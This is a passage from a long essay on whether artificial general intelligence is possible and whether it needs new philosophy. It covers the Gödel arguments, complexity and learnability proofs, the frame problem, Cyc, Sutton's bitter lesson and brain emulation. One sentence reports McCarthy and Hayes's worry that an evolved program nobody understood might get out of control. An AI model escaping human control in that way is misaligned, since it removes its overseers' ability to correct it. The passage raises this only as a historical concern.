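A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, laid out so that a machine can check each step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to number the statements and proofs of such a system, so that claims about what it proves become claims about numbers. For any consistent system F that includes basic arithmetic, he could then write a statement G that amounts to:

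G: "F does not prove G."

If F proved G, it would also prove that G is provable in F, since proofs in F can be checked within F. But that statement is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G. This is what G states, so G is true.

Lucas used this result as follows.

1. A computer works by fixed rules, so the theorems it can prove are those of some formal system F.
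2. If F is consistent, the computer cannot prove G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something the computer cannot.
5. The same argument works against every computer, so no computer is equal to a human mind.

The mistake is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. The computer can prove this conditional too, because Gödel's reasoning can be carried out inside F. To assert G itself, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Gödel also proved that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency, so the computer cannot take this step. But Lucas has given no reason to think that the mathematician can. Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960.

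We do have good reasons to believe that some simple systems are consistent. Nearly all mathematicians trust ordinary arithmetic to be consistent, and a computer with somewhat stronger axioms can prove it. But Lucas's argument has to work when F captures everything a particular mathematician could ever prove. A program like that might be billions of lines long, and nobody could tell by reading it whether two of its theorems would ever conflict. Experts have been wrong about far shorter systems. In 1902, when the second volume of Gottlob Frege's work on the foundations of arithmetic was already at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that his axioms led to a contradiction.

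The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made the point with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true. Everyone else can say so, but nobody would infer from this that Lucas has an inferior mind.

Penrose later offered a subtler version. Suppose a mathematician believes that she is the system F and that her methods never lead to falsehoods. She will then trust the enlarged system made of F and the assumption "I am F", so she can conclude that the enlarged system's Gödel statement is true. But her reasoning uses only what the enlarged system contains, and that system is supposed to be unable to prove the statement. Penrose infers that she is not F. Chalmers replied in 1995 that she should instead give up her certainty that her methods are sound, because this certainty leads to a contradiction whether or not she is a machine.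 It is an easy belief to give up, since Frege trusted his own axioms and they turned out to be inconsistent.

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that people can never solve. Lucas has to show that no such problems exist, but he has no argument for this.

Human mathematicians also make mistakes and correct them, and a computer can do the same. Alan Turing observed in 1947 that theorems of this kind place no limit on a machine that is allowed to make mistakes. Even if people did have the ability that Lucas describes, it would hardly matter to AGI defined by performance, because educated adults are never asked to judge the Gödel statements of their own brains.

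### Physics that no computer can follow

Penrose accepts that brains are physical. Since he also thinks that mathematicians do what no computer can, he concludes that physics must include a process that no computer can simulate. Known physics offers no clear example, so he calls for new physics and expects to find it in quantum measurement, in which a system spread over several possible states settles into one. He suggests that gravity brings this about after a time of roughly

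t = ħ ÷ E

where ħ is a constant of quantum theory and E is an energy that grows with the difference between the gravitational fields of the possible states. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons, and that the outcome affects thought in a non-computable way.

In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the warm surroundings in a brain would destroy such quantum states within about 10⁻¹³ seconds. A nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, ten billion times as long. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated times of up to a ten-thousandth of a second, which is still shorter than an impulse. Even if quantum effects in microtubules lasted long enough, Penrose would also need a non-computable process, because a computer can simulate standard quantum mechanics, though often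 very slowly. His only reason to believe in such a process is the argument from Gödel.

In 2025, the physicists Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss, Arshid Shabir and Francesco Marino revived this line of thought in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. They treat a final theory of physics as a formal system from which an algorithm derives every fact, including the existence of space and time. Gödel's theorem implies that such a system would leave some truths unproved. They hold that people can reach these truths only through understanding that follows no algorithm. They also conclude that the universe cannot be a computer simulation, because every simulation runs an algorithm. If they were right, the universality of computation would be false.

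Conway's Game of Life shows what is wrong with this inference. Its world is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. No general method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out, so this world contains undecidable truths. But a cheap computer can simulate it perfectly, because each step only requires counting neighbours.

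Real physics also contains undecidable questions. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no general method can determine whether a material has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. Their proof applies to idealised materials of infinite size, but a brain is finite and a conversation lasts a finite time. A simulated brain has to compute its next state from its present one, which doesn't require settling every question about its infinite future. To support the capability premise, someone would have to identify a process in the brain whose next step no computer could calculate closely enough, and undecidability in a theory of everything does not show that such a process exists.

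### Brains as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics but deny that we can use those laws to build anything like it. Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Smith is a philosopher best known for his work on ontologies in the engineer's sense. In the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) hold that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Their core argument has not changed since the first edition, in which Landgrebe and Smith (2022) summarised it roughly as follows.

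1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer this is with software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
3. Such software requires a mathematical model that predicts how the brain and nervous system behave.
4. They form a complex system, and nobody can build predictive models of this sort for complex systems.
5. So AGI is impossible.

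Landgrebe and Smith think the same reasoning rules out a machine with the general intelligence of a crow. For the second edition, they extended the argument to large language models and added a chapter on the limits of physics.

They distinguish complex systems from merely complicated ones. A complex system's behaviour can depend on its distant past, as when a remark at dinner goes back to a quarrel ten years earlier, and averages hide what matters about it. Small errors in a model of it also grow exponentially. An error that begins at one part in ten billion and doubles at every step will be larger than the quantity being predicted after 34 steps. They regard turbulence in a fluid as one of the simplest complex systems, and even turbulence can't be predicted exactly.

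Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, answers that matching an ability does not require an exact model of whatever has it. He distinguishes emulating a system, which means doing what it does in the same way, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. AGI needs only the results, and they don't have to match any particular person's, since human intelligence covers a wide range and a machine only has to come within it. People also act on incomplete models of the world. Human drivers don't have to prove mathematically that they won't crash, and a self-driving car would be good enough if it had fewer serious accidents than they do.

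He also asks why prediction should matter. No weather model can predict whether it will rain in Oslo on a given day three months from now, but a good one can generate three months of realistic weather. Similarly, a machine could hold an intelligent conversation without being able to predict what any actual person would have said. Engineers often build things whose behaviour they can't work out in advance. They train neural networks without being able to tell from the equations what the networks will write, and Rapaport observes that people build steam engines without being able to analyse them completely.

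Landgrebe and Smith have since denied that their argument demands perfection. They say that mathematics cannot model a complex system adequately at any level of exactness, and that nobody can explain even how a parrot deals with a situation it has never met. This may be true, but their argument then depends on step 2. If general intelligence can be achieved without modelling the brain, the limits of brain models don't rule it out. Rapaport compares the argument to saying that people can reach the moon only by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. His comparison shows a gap in the argument, but it doesn't show that another route to general intelligence exists.

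Rapaport finds a second gap in step 4. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean impossibility in the strict mathematical sense, as with the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can always determine whether another will finish, by showing that such a program would lead to a contradiction. Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof for complex systems. They review the methods mathematicians have now, argue that each fails, and cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that no better method will come. This is evidence that the problem is very hard, but it doesn't rule out a method nobody has thought of.

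In the first edition of their book, published in August 2022, Landgrebe and Smith treated mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI. They held that nobody could even begin to collect the data for training a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November gave their argument an early test. Rapaport remarks that ChatGPT arguably does give such responses, though he agrees with them that it doesn't understand what it produces. If understanding is the issue, the argument is now about whether a machine has a mind, rather than what it can do.

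### A theorem about learning from people

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists. But they argue, with a proof, that nobody can find it by machine learning in any realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and the ways people behave in them. Her data contain no errors and no bias, and she may use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, whose behaviour is human-like. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of those that a person might show in situation s. A program that chose at random would be right with probability |Bₛ| ÷ |B|. Dr. Ingenia's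 program has to do slightly better:

probability that A(s) is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

Here n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose there are a thousand possible behaviours, ten of which are human-like, and situations take 100 bits to describe. A random guess would be right 1% of the time, so with a margin of 1/n the program would pass by being right 2% of the time. She doesn't have to succeed on every attempt, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

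Even this modest task is intractable, according to van Rooij and colleagues. A method is tractable if the time it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of n, so a method whose time grows exponentially is intractable. The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1, and has to determine whether some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver is guaranteed that one of the two is true.

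1. Suppose that some tractable method could always do Dr. Ingenia's job.
2. Give it the data from any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh data, repeat the whole process many times, and keep the best score.
4. If a perfect program exists, the method will almost certainly produce one that beats chance. If none exists, nothing it produces can do so. The best score therefore solves the puzzle.
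5. But Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which almost nobody expects a tractable method to exist.
6. So no tractable method can always do Dr. Ingenia's job.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI produced in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look human in casual tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They think the real problem is at least as hard as the theorem shows, because real engineers have messier data than the hypothetical Dr. Ingenia.

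Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in step 2. The data in a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including the output of a cryptographic function designed to look like noise. Dr. Ingenia's data come from people. A method might learn well from human behaviour but fail on cryptographic output, and it would then do her job without solving the puzzle. The proof shows that no tractable method learns *every* such pattern, which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the patterns that can't be learned.

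He adds that if the proof worked, it would work equally well against other kinds of learning. With "the labels that people give to photographs" in place of "human behaviour", the same steps would show that no computer can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection used to test image recognition, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Computers have classified ImageNet pictures successfully since 2012. A general problem can be hard even when many cases of it are easy. For example, no one knows a fast way to tell whether an arbitrary list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all be met together, but there is one for lists where each condition mentions at most two variables.

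Human data are highly structured. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs contain edges, surfaces and objects. Learning systems can use this structure through inductive biases, built-in tendencies to try some kinds of pattern before others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet were designed to look for the same local features everywhere in a picture. Guerzhoy says that a valid proof would have to define human behaviour precisely and then show that no inductive bias suits it.

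A defender might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pencil and paper, so human behaviour must include unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy accepts that some of it is unlearnable. For example, no machine can predict messages written in a secret, perfectly random code, but a machine doesn't need to do this to be intelligent. Learning may also become much easier if the data include the pencil marks. He does not claim to have proved the opposite, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is fully learnable.

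The low pass mark is also a problem for the argument. Van Rooij and colleagues cite the many errors of existing systems as what the theorem would lead us to expect. But in the example above, a program that is right 2% of the time still passes, despite making a huge number of errors. They can reply that success in small situations will not last as situations become more complex. We cannot work out from the theorem where that would begin, because it describes how difficulty grows and gives no figure for situations of any particular size.

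The theorem's target is also narrower than AGI. Dr. Ingenia has to imitate people, but a machine could match people's abilities without behaving like them. A pocket calculator is excellent at arithmetic and makes none of our typical mistakes. If AGI is defined by performance, a system that solved every problem in a nonhuman way would qualify, and the theorem would not apply to it.

### New science or never

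Some of these arguments imply that new science is necessary, while others imply it would not help. If Beck and Eccles were right, nobody could simulate a brain accurately until neuroscientists discovered how the mind alters the release of chemicals. Programmers could then include that effect in the simulation. Penrose's argument is the clearest scientific version of the requirement claim. It implies that an ordinary computer will never match a mathematician, but he allows that engineers who understood the new physics might build another kind of device that would.

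Lucas's argument implies that no discovery would ever remove the limit on a machine that follows fixed rules, because adding the discovery to the rules would only produce another formal system with its own Gödel statement. Faizal and his co-authors likewise say that no discovery could make the universe computable, but they draw no conclusion about AGI from this in the argument described here.

Landgrebe and Smith say "not ever", but their claim depends on a forecast that mathematics will not advance far enough. University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* (2022) quotes Smith as saying that overcoming the barriers would require a revolution in mathematics more important than the invention of calculus, and that they are not holding their breath. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem covers only learners that must cope with every possible pattern, although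 they present it as a barrier that no future learning method can cross. A better scientific account of human thought might therefore show engineers which inductive biases to build in.

Anyone who argues that artificial general intelligence requires new ontology and philosophy has to choose between these conclusions. If no machine can ever have general intelligence, new philosophy would not help anyone build one. Deutsch thinks the right theory would let builders succeed, so he would have to reject the arguments that it can never be done.

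## What the history of AI and engineering shows

AI researchers have tried starting with philosophy. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a program needs a general picture of the world before it can act intelligently, so its designers must take a view of what knowledge is and how anyone gets it. John McCarthy, who had named the field in 1955, and Patrick Hayes wanted a program that stored its beliefs as sentences of formal logic and acted once it had proved that a plan would work.

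In "Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence" (1969), John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes chose not to wait for philosophers, who had failed to agree in 2,500 years. They assumed that the physical world exists, that the senses provide information about it, and that common sense and science are both roughly right. They still had to state the common-sense view precisely enough for a computer to use it, which they expected to be very difficult. In the same paper they ran into the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying everything an action leaves unchanged, which philosophers had overlooked.

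### The frame problem

One of McCarthy and Hayes's proofs concerned a person who looks up a number in the telephone book and calls it. To complete the proof, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. In logic, a rule that states what an action changes doesn't imply that everything else stays the same. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts that might change, a programmer could need up to 100,000 statements, one for each pair, saying that the action leaves the fact unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem.

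Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* illustrates a broader version of the problem with a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot works out that it can save the battery by pulling out the wagon that holds it. It knows that the bomb is on the same wagon, but doesn't realise that the bomb will come too. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off while this robot is still proving irrelevant facts, such as that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot is designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, but the bomb explodes while it sits outside the room, listing thousands of consequences to ignore.

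Logicians tried to solve the narrow problem with a default rule: an action doesn't change a fact unless there is reason to think it does. Ordinary logic can't express this rule because it never lets new information cancel a conclusion. Researchers devised logics that do, but the first ones gave odd results. If someone loads a gun, waits, and fires at a turkey, the turkey should die. But the rules also allowed a story in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and the turkey lives, because both stories break the default only once. Later versions handled such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the narrow problem as more or less solved.

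The broader problem is how to tell what is relevant. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it should notice that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf is empty if it is cleaning the cupboard. A programmer can write rules about which facts matter for which task, but the robot then has to recognise the task, which seems to require more rules.

The default rule also depends on a choice of categories. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes every particle in the universe, since each stops being a fridgeon, and it is no longer true that most actions leave most things as they were. Fodor asked what principle excludes categories like this one, and philosophers have not agreed on an answer. Engineers have never needed an answer to leave the category out of a robot's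 program. Children also leave it out of their thinking without a theory of why it is a bad one.

### Dreyfus's ontological assumption

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that AI's difficulties came from a mistaken assumption about the world, that everything essential to intelligent behaviour consists of separate facts whose meaning doesn't depend on context. He called this the ontological assumption. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart connect it with Wittgenstein's early philosophy, in which the mind makes pictures of facts. They describe AI as an attempt to find basic elements in a person or computer that mirror the basic objects of the world.

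McCarthy had treated "I am at home" as a fact about where someone is. Dreyfus answered that people can be at home while out in the garden, and that someone who owns a house but hasn't moved in yet isn't at home even in its living room. Whether the phrase applies depends on ownership, furniture and habits, and those depend on context too. He thought that giving a program more facts would not help, because it would have to select the ones that mattered. That selection depends on the context, which the program could identify only from further facts. He thought people escape this regress because they always start from within some situation, with a body, needs and a culture. He predicted that no program working from context-free facts would achieve ordinary human understanding.

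AI researchers were scathing about Dreyfus's argument. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert of MIT replied to an early version of it, saying that Dreyfus's analysis would matter to robotics only if computers had to follow crude behaviourist models, and that his facts were almost always wrong. Dreyfus had indeed been dismissive of chess programs, and in 1967 he lost a game to one.

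Dreyfus did better than his critics on the larger question of whether intelligence could be built from rules and facts. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a new edition of his 1972 book, he could describe that attempt as a thing of the past (Dreyfus, 1992). But his case was always weaker against machines that learn. In 1972 he allowed that a computer might start with a few reflexes, as a baby does, and learn from there, though he doubted that this would explain how flexible understanding develops. He later argued that an artificial neural network would not generalise as people do unless it shared their needs and had a body like theirs.

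A sentence from 1960 is a small test of this. When "The box was in the pen" is said of a child's lost toy box, "pen" means a playpen, and the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work that out. Dreyfus agreed that the sentence was hard but thought Bar-Hillel had missed the role of the situation, since in a spy film "pen" might well mean a fountain pen. Today's language models handle both readings easily, although they have no needs or bodies.

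### Writing common sense down

Hayes had meanwhile set out to write the ontology himself. His *Naive Physics Manifesto* (1979) proposed stating in logic what everyone knows about objects, space, movement and substances, without at first considering any program that would use it. Liquids alone took a long paper. A lake remains the same lake as water flows through it, but water spilled from a jug remains the same water in a new shape and place. Hayes therefore had to identify liquids in two ways, by the space that holds them and as quantities of stuff. Few researchers followed him. In 1987 Drew McDermott, one of the leading supporters of this kind of work, gave it up because he had concluded that most everyday thinking isn't deduction, so even correct axioms would be of limited use to a program.

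In 1984 Doug Lenat and Mary Shepherd began a much larger attempt, Cyc, which was to contain the common sense that writers take for granted. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives examples: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. The plan was to write a million such statements by hand, after which Cyc would have enough knowledge to start learning more by reading in the mid-1990s. Lenat says they knew they had little chance of success but saw no alternative.

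| Date of account | Work so far | Statements written by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 100 person-years | about 1 million |
| 2023 | 2,000 person-years | tens of millions |

Cycorp, the company Lenat founded to develop Cyc, puts spending in the first decade at $100 million.

The Cyc team at first put all its statements into one large pool, stripped of their context as far as possible. But "You can usually see people's noses" is false in the dark, so the team began to label every statement with the contexts in which it holds, a considerable concession to Dreyfus. Lenat also stopped looking for a single correct account of time, space or causation, which he said had troubled philosophers for four thousand years. Cyc, the most determined attempt to write down an ontology, went ahead without settling which ontology was right. It contains several models of time, each good enough for common cases.

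In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) give an example of how Cyc reasons. Given that a person sees their daughter take her first step, Cyc can infer that the person is smiling. Its rules include that people love their children, that a first step is an achievement, and that people are happy when someone they love achieves something. Cyc can then show every step of the argument, which is an advantage over a language model. But its general deduction method was too slow. More than a million queries in a row that relied on it ran out of time, so the team switched it off and used over 1,100 specialised reasoners, including one for quadratic equations. Lenat and Marcus admit that Cyc often doesn't know enough, and that it handles English less well than chatbots do.

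Cyc found customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a version that helped doctors search for suitable patients, and another that flagged possible insider dealing because two people had once sat next to each other and so presumably knew each other. But Cyc did not become the independent reader Lenat had planned. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), Wolfram calls it "a magnificent experiment" but says he himself never managed to use it.

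Cyc's shortcomings are hard to blame on a shortage of facts. In 1968 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky guessed that a machine would need 100,000 items of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million would be enough for a very great intelligence. He invited doubters to multiply by ten, and Cyc passed even the resulting ten million.

Cyc's disappointing results don't settle whether AGI requires new ontology and philosophy, because both sides would have expected them. Supporters of the claim can say that Lenat's team wrote down the wrong ontology, while opponents can say that no ontology written by hand would have worked. The results researchers got after they stopped writing ontologies are more informative.

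### Smith's diagnosis and Sutton's lesson

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued that early AI relied on a mistaken ontology, in which the world consists of neat objects with definite properties. A map of a rocky bay may show exactly thirty islands, but someone in a rowing boat finds rocks that are islands only at low water, and shoals that join two islands into one. Smith held that people themselves divide the world into objects, in ways that suit their purposes. He thought learning systems succeeded partly because they can respond to a lot of fine detail without first forcing it into tidy categories.

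Smith also thought these systems only calculate, which he called reckoning. Judgment, in his sense, requires caring whether one's picture of the world is true and taking responsibility for what one does based on it. A program may read X-rays more accurately than a radiologist without caring whether the patient lives.

Smith's account of why early AI failed is persuasive, but it doesn't show that AGI requires new ontology and philosophy. His book came out seven years after neural networks had transformed image recognition, and the engineers who built them had not first adopted his view of objects. His account of judgment also doesn't distinguish a lack of concern that affects a system's decisions from one that doesn't. If a lack of concern leads to bad decisions in unfamiliar cases, testers can look for them and engineers can try to reduce them. If it doesn't affect decisions, Smith has identified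 something missing from the system as a mind, but AGI defined by performance doesn't need it.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, drew a blunter conclusion the same year in his essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their systems, which helps at first, but that general methods using more computation eventually do better. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how masters understand the game. Statistical methods overtook hand-written knowledge of words and sounds in speech recognition, and learned features replaced designed ones in computer vision.

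The explanation is partly economic. If the cost of computation halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after one decade and about 1,000 times as much after two decades. Hand-written knowledge grows only as fast as people can write. Sutton also thought that the contents of minds are too complicated to write down. He almost exactly reversed McCarthy and Hayes's earlier advice by telling researchers to stop building in simple ideas about space and objects and instead build methods that could discover such things.

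The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that people still build a great deal into these systems. Designers chose to bias image-recognition networks towards local patterns, and grandmasters helped Deep Blue's makers tune the rules it used to judge positions. Sutton's examples also come from tasks with a clear score, such as games won or words recognised, and Deutsch would say that creating explanations has no such score. Still, in each case a system worked well without anyone first finding the right ontology of its subject.

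Some of McCarthy and Hayes's contemporaries thought that intelligence is the ability to predict how a sequence will continue, an idea that now underlies language models. McCarthy and Hayes rejected it, objecting that a machine would first have to turn its experience into a sequence, which is harder than prediction. They added that a football fan doesn't predict every flicker of light on the field, but may predict that a tired team will start to drop the ball. Engineers now train language models mainly to predict the next piece of a text. This avoids the problem of encoding experience, because the people who wrote the text had already done it, using words such as "team" and "tired". The text therefore gives the models many human categories to start from, but these are ordinary categories that nobody had to revise first. Experiments are needed to determine whether the models form similar categories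 internally.

### Engines before thermodynamics

Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, had a steam engine pumping water out of a mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how much work such engines could do in 1824, and physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. In modern terms, Carnot's limit is

greatest possible efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

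with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 373 degrees (100 °C) and a condenser at 303 degrees (30 °C), the limit is 1 − 303/373, or about 19%. Newcomen's engines managed less than 1%. He could build an engine without the theory, but the theory later showed engineers that hotter steam would let them do much better. Carnot, moreover, believed that heat was a weightless fluid. He got the limit right with the wrong ontology.

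New ideas about what exists may have helped Newcomen build his steam engine, even though he did not need a finished theory of heat. In his engine, cold water condenses the steam under a piston, and the weight of the atmosphere then pushes the piston down into the partial vacuum. Many followers of Aristotle had held that a vacuum was impossible, and scholars began to change their minds only after Evangelista Torricelli's experiments with mercury in the 1640s. Historians disagree about how much of this Newcomen knew.

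### What the evolution of human minds proves

Natural selection built human minds without a theory. McCarthy and Hayes conceded that programmers might build intelligent programs in the same way, by mutating programs in a demanding artificial environment, and that this would bypass the philosophical problems. They thought this approach was dangerous, since a program that nobody understood might get out of control, and they expected researchers to succeed sooner by understanding intelligence.

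The fact that evolution produced human intelligence may tell us very little about how likely it was to do so. Whether intelligence like ours evolves on one in ten planets with life or one in a trillion, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it did evolve. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this selection effect in 2012, and philosophers disagree about how to correct for it.

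Other animals provide better evidence. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a simple nervous system, yet octopuses solve puzzles. Crows make tools. The evolution of clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems was therefore probably not a fluke. But only one lineage has produced science, so the step from clever animals to science could still have been extremely unlikely.

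Repeating evolution in a computer would also take a vast amount of computation. Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The fastest scientific supercomputer of 2025 managed about 2 × 10¹⁸, so even the lowest estimate would require a machine about five trillion times faster. Engineers might find shortcuts, since evolution wasn't directed at intelligence and most of the process contributed nothing to it. The argument therefore shows that a mind can arise without anyone understanding how, but it leaves open whether people could build one that way in practice.

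### Copying a brain

Brain emulation would copy a person's brain the way a photocopier copies a page of Chinese, without needing to understand the content. Researchers would map the brain's neurons and connections, measure how the parts behave, and run the whole thing as a program. If the universality of computation holds and the copy were accurate enough, the program would think, though people might still not know how.

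Researchers finished the wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986. In 2024 they published one of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and in late 2025 another team released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The largest map of mammalian brain tissue, from April 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex and contains about 500 million connections. A whole mouse brain is roughly 500 times as large, and nobody has mapped one. Images of a cubic millimetre of human cortex made in 2024 took up 1.4 million gigabytes. At that rate, images of a whole human brain, which is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, would take up about 1.7 trillion gigabytes.

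Decades after mapping the worm's wiring, researchers still can't reproduce everything it does, because the map omits how strong each connection is and how chemicals drifting between cells alter their behaviour. Work on the fly has been more encouraging. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a simple model from the fly's wiring that treated all the neurons as largely alike, and correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts when it tastes sugar.

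Even copying requires some understanding. Someone who designs a photocopier has to know that the copy must reproduce the marks on the page but not the smell of the paper. People trying to emulate a brain must also find out which details of a neuron affect what it does, but they could do that through neuroscience, without a theory of how minds create explanations.

### The bomb, where theory came first

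Nuclear weapons are the best example of a technology that did require new ontology. James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932. Six years later, chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms with neutrons, and physicists soon worked out that each split released more neutrons, which might split further atoms. The first bomb exploded in 1945. Its designers needed to know about a kind of particle that physicists had not discovered fifteen years earlier, and a new kind of particle counts as new ontology in the philosopher's sense.

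Trial and error would not have replaced this knowledge. Suppose that each split atom causes, on average, 0.9 further splits. After 66 rounds, a thousand splits will have dwindled to about one. If the average is 1.1, they will have grown to more than half a million. Someone who piled up uranium below the threshold would see nothing happen, and only a person with the theory would know what to measure. A slow chain reaction did occur naturally about two billion years ago, in a uranium deposit in what is now Gabon. But a bomb needs highly concentrated material, which was enormously expensive to produce, and nobody would have paid for it without a good idea of what it would do.

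Whether AGI is more like an engine or a bomb depends on whether builders can tell they are getting closer, as with Goertzel's painter and Deutsch's skyscraper. AI systems have so far improved by degrees, with more data and computation, which makes them look more like engines. That record doesn't rule out a threshold further on, and Deutsch, who thinks no progress in AI is progress towards AGI, in effect believes there is one. The bomb also shows that a project can need new ontology without needing to settle every philosophical question the ontology raises. The physicists at Los Alamos needed the neutron, but they didn't need to agree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, which physicists still dispute.

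### The ideas behind deep learning

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, depended on an idea as well as on computing power. Its central method, backpropagation, calculates how much each connection contributed to an error. Suppose a network multiplies an input of 1 by a weight of 2 and then by a weight of 3. It outputs 6, but the right answer is 5. A small increase in the first weight raises the output by three times that amount, because the result is then multiplied by 3. The same increase in the second weight raises the output by only twice that amount. The method therefore lowers the first weight more, say to 1.97, and the second to 2.98, which reduces the output to 5.87. Training consists mostly of repeating this across many examples and billions of weights. The idea was hard to develop, and researchers discovered it several times before it became widely known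 in 1986. But it was a new use of ordinary calculus, and nobody had to change their view of what knowledge is.

In McCarthy's programs, a concept was a symbol, like a word in a sentence. In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton and others proposed that a concept could be a pattern of activity across many units, with similar concepts having similar patterns. Linguists in the 1950s had already suggested that people can learn much of a word's meaning from the words around it, and Wittgenstein had come to think that the meaning of a word is often its use. These claims about what thought and meaning are came before the machines that relied on them, so supporters of the requirement claim can fairly point to them.

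But engineers tried these ideas without waiting for anyone to establish them. Philosophers still disagree about whether meaning is use, and the networks work either way. Sometimes a method worked even though the explanation for it turned out to be wrong. In 2015 two Google researchers introduced batch normalisation, a way of rescaling the signals inside a network during training, and explained why it helped. Three years later, when the method was in use almost everywhere, a team at MIT found evidence that the explanation was mistaken.

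## Experiments on whether models form their own concepts

If a machine can acquire workable categories by training, its builders don't have to supply an ontology. Language models use words such as "team" and "tired" well enough to suggest that this has happened, though someone might put a word in the right places without any concept of what it stands for. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a program trained only on text has no way to learn what words mean, and that its ignorance would eventually show. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.)

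### The octopus argument

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which replies tend to follow which messages, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A describes a catapult she has invented for throwing coconuts and asks for suggestions. The octopus has no idea what rope or coconuts are, so it sends back something B often said, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from the few sticks she has, the octopus has nothing useful to send.

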